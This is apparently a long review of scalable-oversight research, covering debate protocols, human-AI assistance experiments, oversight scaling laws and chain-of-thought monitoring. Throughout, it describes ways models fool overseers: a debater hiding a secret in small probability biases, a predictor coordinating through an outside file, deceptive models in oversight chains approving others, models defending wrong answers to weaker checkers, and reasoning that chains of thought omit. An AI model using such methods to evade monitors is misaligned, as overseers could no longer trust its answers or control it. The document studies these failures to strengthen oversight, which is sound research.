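The method requires the result to be robust, meaning it stays the same if up to a share ε of the human judgments are changed. The result can then be wrong only if a rule is broken or more than that share of the judgments are false. If ε is 5%, the overseer checks 36 judgments, and the chance of missing every false one is at most 0.95^36, or about 16%. Allowing for errors in the other tests, a false result passes with probability at most one-third. Repeating the whole test 26 times reduces this to less than one in a trillion.

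This guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power. An honest model's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The overseer reads a description of the computation once, and its remaining work depends mainly on ε and on the length of the question and the answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi had already shown that a single adviser can be enough for robust computations, but their protocols required much more work from the overseer.

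This guarantee therefore depends on the predictor's memory, not its size. Guan and colleagues stress that it fails if the predictor has any storage that the overseer does not rewind. For example, a predictor could coordinate its answers by leaving notes for itself in an outside file.

Robustness resembles stability, but it applies only to the human judgments. A calculation can have a million mechanical steps, all of them necessary, because the overseer's tests cover the whole record. But if a conclusion depends on 100 separate human judgments all being right, the overseer would have to check every one and would save no human effort. The model also has to produce a complete record in steps that the computation defines. Like doubly-efficient debate, the method cannot verify an expert hunch that nobody can write out in this form.

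Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the kind of small network that Irving and colleagues had used to classify handwritten digits. Each computation ran this network on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether a majority of the outputs matched a given digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million. At every size, the overseer needed a median of 74 to 80 outputs from the network, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the overseer took about an eighth as long as a direct calculation, and the model being checked took about 60 times as long.

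The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the overseer's work hardly grows, but not that realistic questions are robust, since Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the vote was not close. As they point out, an overseer could also estimate a simple majority without the model's help by sampling about the same number of answers. The protocol is therefore useful only when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority.

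### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

The theorems about debate mostly describe how good debaters would behave. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, instead study how a model learns to debate well. They also think a powerful AI's main advantage is more likely to be facts it has learned about the world that people have not than an ability to solve the hardest computational problems. If so, capping the predictor's computing time might leave much of its advantage in place.

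In Lechner and colleagues' model, a new question arrives in each round. One debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, both present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one the judge actually follows. They see the verdict but never learn the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

Lechner and colleagues' main theorem concerns debaters who cooperate to learn as quickly as possible. The "debate learning dimension" of a set of possible judges is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force by choosing every question and verdict, as long as the verdicts are consistent with at least one judge in the set. The theorem shows that this dimension equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case. If the dimension is infinite, no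 deterministic strategy can guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

Opposed debaters can do much worse, partly because of how developers reward them. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. One always leads the judge to the truth, and with the other, the judge accepts whatever the responder says. The proposer tries combinations of an answer and an argument at random, and drops a combination only when it loses.

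If the responder always contradicts the proposer, every wrong combination loses, and the proposer tries 1.5 of them on average before finding the right one. But if the responder always agrees, there is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the uninformative argument, wins, and repeats the mistake forever. The proposer therefore makes at least 250 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds.

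A responder that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to contradict its opponent, because every strategy loses every round against a perfect proposer. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose evaluating debaters by regret, which for the responder counts only losses it could have avoided, and this fixes the example. They also construct another set of judges for which opposed debaters that minimise regret can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

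Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look more closely at training debaters to cooperate. That may speed up learning, but it assumes that both debaters have the goal of finding the right answer. Researchers originally set debaters against each other because a predictor might not have that goal.

The results about unreliable judges are more worrying. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in k rounds. A learner that sees the true answers in all but k rounds can keep its mistakes close to k in the long run, but in a debate where the learning dimension is d, mistakes may grow in proportion to k × d. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for every value of d, this happens with some sets of judges, and that a randomised strategy makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore train a predictor that is wrong much more often.

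### What a correct verdict leaves uncontrolled

A debater that has to reach the right verdict may still have many true arguments to choose from. It can decide which facts to mention, how to present them and in what order. In a debate about whether caffeine helps people learn, for example, a debater could win by citing accurate studies that it chose partly to improve the judge's opinion of a particular coffee company.

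*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models this as a debater with two objectives. The "task objective" is to win the debate. The "latent objective" is some other effect on the judge, which the debater pursues only as far as it can while keeping an acceptable chance of winning. The formal analysis covers one latent objective, revealing information about a hidden fact unrelated to the question. It measures how much the messages reveal, whether or not the judge notices.

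They apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater states the probability that a person would answer yes to each question. The judge can check these probabilities only approximately, so the judge does not penalize a small bias. If the result of the debate is not very sensitive (K = 1 in the earlier notation), the judge rejects a stated probability only when it differs from people's answers by at least 1 in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

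A debater could exploit this by stating 50.1% instead of 50% when its secret is "yes", and 49.9% when it is "no". If the debate contained a million such steps, the transcript would have about 501,000 yes answers for a "yes" secret and 499,000 for a "no", with a typical random variation of 500. Someone who counted the answers could guess the secret correctly about 98% of the time. The bias would change the probability of the final result by at most 0.1 percentage points.

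Holland and colleagues show that even when each round reveals very little, the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the bias, until the transcript has revealed the whole secret. The debater loses if the bias is too large, but a range of smaller biases can reveal a good deal with almost no penalty to the debater.

The judge reaches the right verdict, so this is not deception in the sense used so far. The concern behind the theorem is that a debater could change what the judge believes about other matters, but the theorem does not show that this is possible. A prover might similarly hide information in her choice of subclaims, which the paper on prover-estimator debate lists as an open problem.

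As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opposing debater look for biases that persist across several rounds, since a bias too small to detect in one round may become visible over many. This narrows the range of biases that a debater can get away with, but it gives the judge more work and does not prevent a debater from finding another way to send information.

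## Experiments with weaker overseers and AI assistants

The guarantees for debate and rewinding assume that people judge individual steps well. Experiments are needed to test whether an AI assistant helps them do so, and whether that help remains sufficient as the overseen model gets stronger. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight."

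To score an overseer, an experimenter has to know answers that the overseer doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, proposed a method for this known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

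### People with an unreliable chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used answer keys in place of experts. The chatbot had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another group answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

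| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The chatbot, with the best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| A person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

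People working with the chatbot did clearly better than the people or the chatbot alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. In the story task, they asked for quotations and then searched the text for them.

But the chatbot raised people's confidence more than it should have. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, a level higher than their accuracy. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

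The experiment was also small and somewhat favourable to the participants. Each group had five people, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person did better unaided than the chatbot did. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which helped participants learn which strategies worked. An overseer would not get this feedback if the model knew more than anyone else.

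### Critiques written by a model

An assistant can also point out faults in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise what a text says about a given topic, and to criticise such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, unaided or with up to eight critiques from the model. Those given critiques reported about 50% more flaws.

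Some of these extra flaws might have been spurious criticisms that people accepted too readily. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The summary writers judged about the same share of the reported flaws to be valid in both cases (71% and 73%). The critiques therefore helped readers find real flaws, although readers who had them still missed more than half of the planted ones.

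A model may recognise flaws that it doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to produce an answer, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and state what the flaw is. They trained the same model on all three tasks, so its critiques should be able to draw on the same knowledge as its answers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to fault than those of smaller models. But the gap between recognising flaws and stating them did not clearly shrink in larger models. The researchers infer that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in a critique.

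This is a modest version of the SmartVault owner's problem, since the model has information that doesn't reach the overseer. These models learned to write critiques by imitating people, and training gave them no incentive to withhold information, so the result isn't evidence of a motive. Still, an overseer should not treat an empty list of critiques as proof that an answer is sound. Developers could partly compensate by also showing the overseer the model's yes-or-no judgment, which would at least indicate that something was wrong.

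### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the conversations from the chatbot experiment. Despite the experiment's success, people whose final answer to an exam question was right had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

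Longer conversations tended to have more mistakes, which suggests that cross-examining the chatbot may not be what helped. Recchia and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, since hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

A rough calculation shows that deference could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know the answers to some exam questions and guess among four options on the others. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the chatbot's answer to the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, the pair's accuracy should be

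0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

The measured figure was 75.4%. The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes the chatbot does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. But the match means the exam results are weak evidence that people can tell when a model is wrong.

This strategy catches an error only when the person already knows the answer. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same person would raise accuracy by about two percentage points if the chatbot's errors were spread evenly over easy and hard questions. A stronger model's remaining errors are more likely to be on questions the person can't answer, and the person would catch none of those. People would never catch a model that gave misleading answers only to such questions, however carefully they answered the others.

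The story questions are better evidence for assistance. Nobody could know the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of the conversation and accuracy. The participants could also check the chatbot's answers independently, against the text of the story.

Other experiments with people and AI systems are consistent with this. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When people were better than the AI system at a task, the two together usually beat either alone. When the system was better, the two together usually did worse than the system alone. The capability gap is moving toward this second case, although the review found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

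### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions too hard for most participants to answer unaided. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after talking to a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right only 69% of the time. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a single-turn debate, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

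The main experiment gave people much more time and access to the internet. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, each of whom worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

1. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was.
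2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into whether its answer was right.
3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and then gave their final probabilities.

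GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent roughly 16 hours each on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did significantly worse than those without them, but there was no such difference among the remaining 39.

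The research also increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research had some value, but it still made people more confident in the errors they were needed to catch. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants who found no contradictory evidence took that as support. One who had used all the research questions and found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

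The assistant's guidance was part of the problem. Experts judged that, for the 12 items GPT-4 had got wrong, only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% were. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful research question, but participants could not know which it was, and some questions would have taken far longer than 20 minutes to pursue. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the guidance, so a misunderstanding could affect both.

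These results concern two simple kinds of help and an old model. Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, and they designed the study to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. Comparing an assistant's help with simply accepting the model's answer is still useful, because help that does no better has not yet been shown to provide any oversight.

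### Judges who are themselves language models

Many published tests of debate use a more favourable comparison, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it scores no better than chance. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and others (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so a wider capability gap between consultant and judge made the judges less accurate.

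Debate did better than this kind of consultancy in experiments with both human and AI judges. But a deployed model would usually argue for the answer it rates best, and a consultant that does this is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people judging a leading model did better with an oversight protocol than with such a consultant.

Google DeepMind has studied the question on a larger scale, using weaker language models as judges (Kenton and others, 2024). According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), debate beat consultancy across several kinds of task, but gave only a limited improvement over letting the judge answer without help. The DeepMind team suggested that this was partly because it had not trained the debaters to debate. Arnesen and others (2024) did train debaters, and found that this made judges more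 accurate in debates but not in consultancies. These judges were mostly models, so the results don't show how people with the biases seen in the freelancers would respond.

### Turning a capability gap into a probability

Such experiments usually test a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many pairs to see how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a rating based on wins and losses. If the overseer has a rating of E_G in some game and its opponent has a rating of E_H, the overseer wins with probability

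1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. Its win rate falls to 36% if it is rated 100 points lower, 24% if 200 points lower, and about 9% if 400 points lower. To win 99% of the time, it would need to be rated about 800 points higher.

A gap in general ability may be larger or smaller than the gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They assumed that, as general ability increases, skill in a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. For example, if both sides start with the same skill in the game and gain half a point in it for every point of general ability, a general gap of 400 points becomes a gap of 200 in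 the game, and the overseer's chance of winning is 24% instead of 9%.

They applied this to four games between language models:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting.
- In Debate, the overseer judges a three-round debate between models assigned opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, a model adds a hidden flaw to a program, and the overseer inspects the code. The program must still pass its ordinary tests and must fail on an input chosen by the attacker.
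- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape during five simulated months while the overseer tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides the outcome.

At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

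The games also suggest where limiting the overseen model would help. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers won more often, but more capable opponents hardly did. Weakening the opponent would therefore help little in those games, and improving the overseer would help more. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's ability mattered more than the overseer's. But more capable attackers won mainly because they produced a working flaw more often, and they were no better at hiding one.

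These models were following instructions to deceive but hadn't been trained to do it well. The flaws in the programs were often obvious to people. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect people's preferences for style. The percentages are therefore best read as results for these games, though the method offers a way to estimate the risk in more realistic ones.

### When a chain of overseers beats one

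If a model is too much more capable than its overseer, developers could divide the gap into steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted model for the next step. Adding steps makes each one easier, but it also creates more chances to fail because every step has to succeed.

Suppose that skill in the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and that the game gives the overseer an advantage of A points over an equally capable opponent. If developers divide a total gap of D points into n equal steps, the formula of Engels and colleagues gives the whole chain a success probability of

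[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a total gap of 800 points, this works out as follows.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

A chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. In an even game, the overseer has less than a 50% chance at any step with a gap, and multiplying these chances together lowers the overall chance of success. For this gap, four steps are best if the overseer has a 400-point advantage, and about five would be best even if the advantage were enormous.

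The best number of oversight steps also depends on whether one side gains more from general ability than the other. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more, so more steps were better for larger gaps in ability. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more, which eventually gave them the advantage, so two steps were best for a middle range of gaps but one step was best for large gaps.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model which passes oversight can be trusted completely at the next step. But a deceptive model that passed would become the next overseer. It might then deliberately approve more deceptive models, in which case the later steps would provide no protection.

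### Training a model to convince a weaker verifier

Developers can also try to make a strong model's answers easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, introduced by Anil and others in 2021, a strong model (the prover) tries to persuade a weaker one (the verifier) of an answer. The verifier is rewarded for reaching the correct verdict, but the prover has a different objective and may gain by misleading the verifier. Both learn by playing repeatedly. Ideally, the verifier learns to ignore bad arguments and the prover learns to give good ones because they work best.

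Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a powerful system that writes computer programs in a way nobody can follow. The verifier cannot write the programs itself, but it can question the system about whether a program does what the customer asked. They also describe experiments in which Kirchner and others (2024) trained language models in this way over several rounds. The helpful provers became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the resulting solutions easier to check.

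Models can play a game well without producing a reliable verifier. Computer scientists want a verifier to nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover and nearly always reject a false claim, no matter what any prover says. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, in the original game with a single message from the prover, playing the best strategies neither guarantees these two properties nor is required for them. They propose games with several rounds of questions instead.

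It also matters whether training reduces the verifier's average errors or its worst ones. If a verifier is wrong about only 1% of programs but always accepts one kind of faulty program, a prover that discovers this can produce that kind every time. Training for the worst case would address this but is much harder, since a developer can only test the cases in the training data.

Those cases also need known answers. Without them, the developer could reward the prover only for convincing the verifier, and a human simulator would do that. The method therefore relies on the verifier's skill carrying over from problems people can solve to problems they can't. The SmartVault owner relied on the reporter to generalize in a similar way.

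### Two ways a check can fail

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a rule for how much a successful check should count, which the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did not have. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim and carries out a series of checks. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails, and accept it once enough have passed.

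The guarantee depends on two error rates. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let e be the chance that the person carries it out wrongly. In the worst case, a wrongly executed check always passes. A false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most

q + e − qe.

With each passed check, the remaining chance that the person has been fooled shrinks by a known factor. If q is 50% and e is 1%, a false claim passes one check at most 50.5% of the time and five checks at most 3.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of bound holds for a model of any size, even if it has unlimited computing power and adapts its replies to everything the person has asked.

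Accepting true claims requires a further condition, because an honest model may also give an inadequate reply. If it replies adequately with probability a, the chance that a true claim survives n checks is at least

(a × (1 − e))^n.

More checks therefore make a person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Suppose someone needs to verify that a model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers) correctly. They could redo the whole calculation, or they could multiply both the original matrices and the claimed result by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the outcomes. A wrong result passes this second test at most half the time.

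Suppose the person wants to accept wrong results at most 5% of the time and right ones at least 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who redoes the whole calculation makes a mistake 6.2% of the time, which is too often. With the same total effort, the person could carry out five of the random tests, each correctly about 99.1% of the time. If the model also replies adequately 99% of the time, the person accepts a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. If each test were equally reliable, the person could accept up to 6.5% of wrong results with four tests, and might accept fewer than 90% of right ones with six.

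Many claims are harder to check in this way. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check finds it 1% of the time. An organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. With that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would be almost zero.

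The same reasoning explains what went wrong in the online research. Suppose a search finds nothing against 90% of GPT-4's wrong answers (an invented figure) and never finds anything against its right ones. A participant who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should end up only 77% confident. Finding no contradiction felt like confirmation, but participants would usually have found none for a wrong answer either.

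The theorems take the error rates as given. Choosing randomly from a complete list can determine q, but e has to hold for every reply the model might give, including accurate replies presented confusingly. An average over many people and questions would not establish this. Zhang and colleagues did not test any people, but they suggest an experiment comparing one complete check with a series of small ones that take the same total time. Their method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and evidence that the person can inspect, so it would not reveal tampering in the SmartVault that leaves no trace anyone could check.

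### Results with recent models

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model answers a question and a second model challenges the answer before accepting or rejecting it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the still harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer.

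| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% of 47 | 67% of 151 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% of 45 | 54% of 153 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% of 417 | 25% of 96 |
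| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% of 298 | 73% of 215 |

Haiku was a useful overseer of Sonnet on the science questions, but on the harder exam it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Both models were the same size in the two tests, so a limit on the answering model's size that made oversight work on the science questions would have failed on the exam. Haiku may have done worse on the exam because it lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers and challenged only the parts it understood. The stronger pair still accepted right answers twice as often as wrong ones, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

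The researchers also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, an increase that may be due to chance. Both figures are averages over all 198 questions, including ones Haiku could probably answer itself, and they cover only two sets of instructions. A model that had learned to deceive through training, and chose which questions to deceive on, might succeed much more often.

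## Language models that must reason at length in readable text

In the tests with Haiku and the other checking models, the checker could only question another model about its answer. An overseer can often also read the reasoning that current language models write before they answer, called the chain of thought. This text is useful for oversight because transformers already have a limit on how many dependent steps they can carry out between one written word and the next. The limit doesn't restrict a model's size or total computing time.

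### Why long calculations end up in the text

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many operations at once, but it can use only the results of the layers below it.

Suppose the pressure in one of the chemical plant's tanks changes every minute in an irregular way that depends on the minute before, and an engineer asks whether it will be safe at minute 100. Suppose also that the model has 40 layers and that each layer can work out one minute. The calculation then goes as follows:

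1. In the first pass, the top layer reaches minute 40, and the model writes down the pressure.
2. That figure is now part of the text, so it enters the bottom layer on the next pass. The model reaches minute 80 and writes down the pressure again.
3. In the third pass, the model reaches minute 100 after 20 layers and can answer.

The overseer, or a monitoring model assisting the overseer, can read the pressures for minutes 40 and 80. If the pressure at minute 80 is dangerously high but the model answers "safe", the discrepancy needs explaining.

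Writing other words instead would not get the model to minute 100. When the model processes a token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up through the layers or across to later tokens. Information gets from the top layer back to the bottom only as a written token. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token can carry just over 17 bits.

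The limit does not apply to work that a network can do in parallel. Adding up 128 gauge readings takes 127 additions, but a network that adds pairs at the same time needs only seven rounds. A 40-layer model might do this without writing out any steps.

### What theory says about fixed depth

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this argument prominent in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several leading AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. They argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use the text as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. The need for working memory comes from the architecture, but the text is readable because the model first learned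 to predict human writing, and later training could make it less readable.

Formal results support the claim about architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises results showing that shallow Boolean circuits can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. As the input length n grows, the circuit's depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) either stays constant or grows in proportion to log n, depending on the assumptions.

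Under widely believed conjectures, circuits this shallow cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. This is encouraging for an overseer who fears a predictor that plans far ahead, but the results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They do not establish how much a particular model can plan in one pass, and a crude plan may be enough to mislead someone.

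### Counting the steps that leave no text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure called opaque serial depth for particular models. They break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and mark the points people can read, such as the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Researchers usually can't find the shallowest circuit, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function gives an upper bound.

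Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four steps because it also needs two rounds of addition to sum four products in pairs. The output takes three steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition, so the total is nine.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth can also fall as size rises. An automatic method gave a depth of 11,268 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma but only 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", in which each token uses only part of the network. Developers can therefore make a predictor much larger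 without giving it longer chains of unseen reasoning.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and S is the length of the text in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. The table applies it to an invented 40-layer model with a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens.

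| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| The original model | 3,280 |
| Twice the width | 3,440 |
| Twice as many layers | 6,560 |
| The same layers, run four times for each token | 13,120 |
| Internal states fed back 1,000 times instead of written tokens | 3,280,000 |

A "looped" transformer runs the same layers repeatedly. Latent reasoning feeds internal states back into the model, which removes most of the limit. A model that could store internal states in a permanent memory, read them later and add to them would have no fixed limit.

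Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-weight model with a written chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. They also found that depth had grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly made models reason longer by having them write more.

These figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a written token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human-understandable material and developers have neither added outputs with new, unexplained meanings nor altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Developers can check these conditions before training. But the text still counts as readable even if later training makes it incomprehensible, so a low depth guarantees only that long reasoning passes through the tokens.

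*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) provides an example of how much the decision can matter. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 steps. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the upper bound on its depth is 23,571, about 1.1 times the figure for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they do not, the bound is roughly 48 times larger, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. (These bounds come from a different calculation and are not comparable with the limit of 17,000.)

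### How well monitors can read the text

According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), before relying on this limit, developers would need evidence that a model cannot do anything catastrophic without written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous action that does require it.

There is good evidence that monitoring helps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for cheating on programming tasks by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o could be far more effective when it read o3-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and results. The capability gap may therefore matter less when the stronger model has to write down its reasoning.

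In July 2025, Emmons, Jenner and others tested whether models could hide reasoning that they needed. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the models could do the tasks well only with a chain of thought, and they struggled when the researchers tried to get them to complete the tasks without a monitor catching the behaviour it was meant to detect.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured how readable and complete models' chains of thought are when nobody asks the models to hide anything. They collected correct answers to hard questions in science, mathematics and visual reasoning from five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user could follow it) and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer). The models'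 average scores were 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by damaging good examples, for instance by removing an important step, and the scores fell as expected. But a text can contain enough reasoning to reach an answer even if the model used different reasoning. They present the scores as an early warning of declining readability, not as a test against models that try to evade a monitor.

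### Influences that the text leaves out

A model may need to reason in text to reach its answer without needing the text to process what the overseer is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with difficult classification tasks. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's history and laboratory results.

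The researchers removed one detail at a time and measured how often the model still gave the right diagnosis. If a model is right 50% of the time with a detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

of the right answers. In a monitorable model, at least 20% of the chains of thought that lead to the right answer should mention the detail as a reason. To make sure the model needed its written reasoning, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis immediately.

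The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these right answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A note in the record that the patient might be taking thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never included either as a reason.

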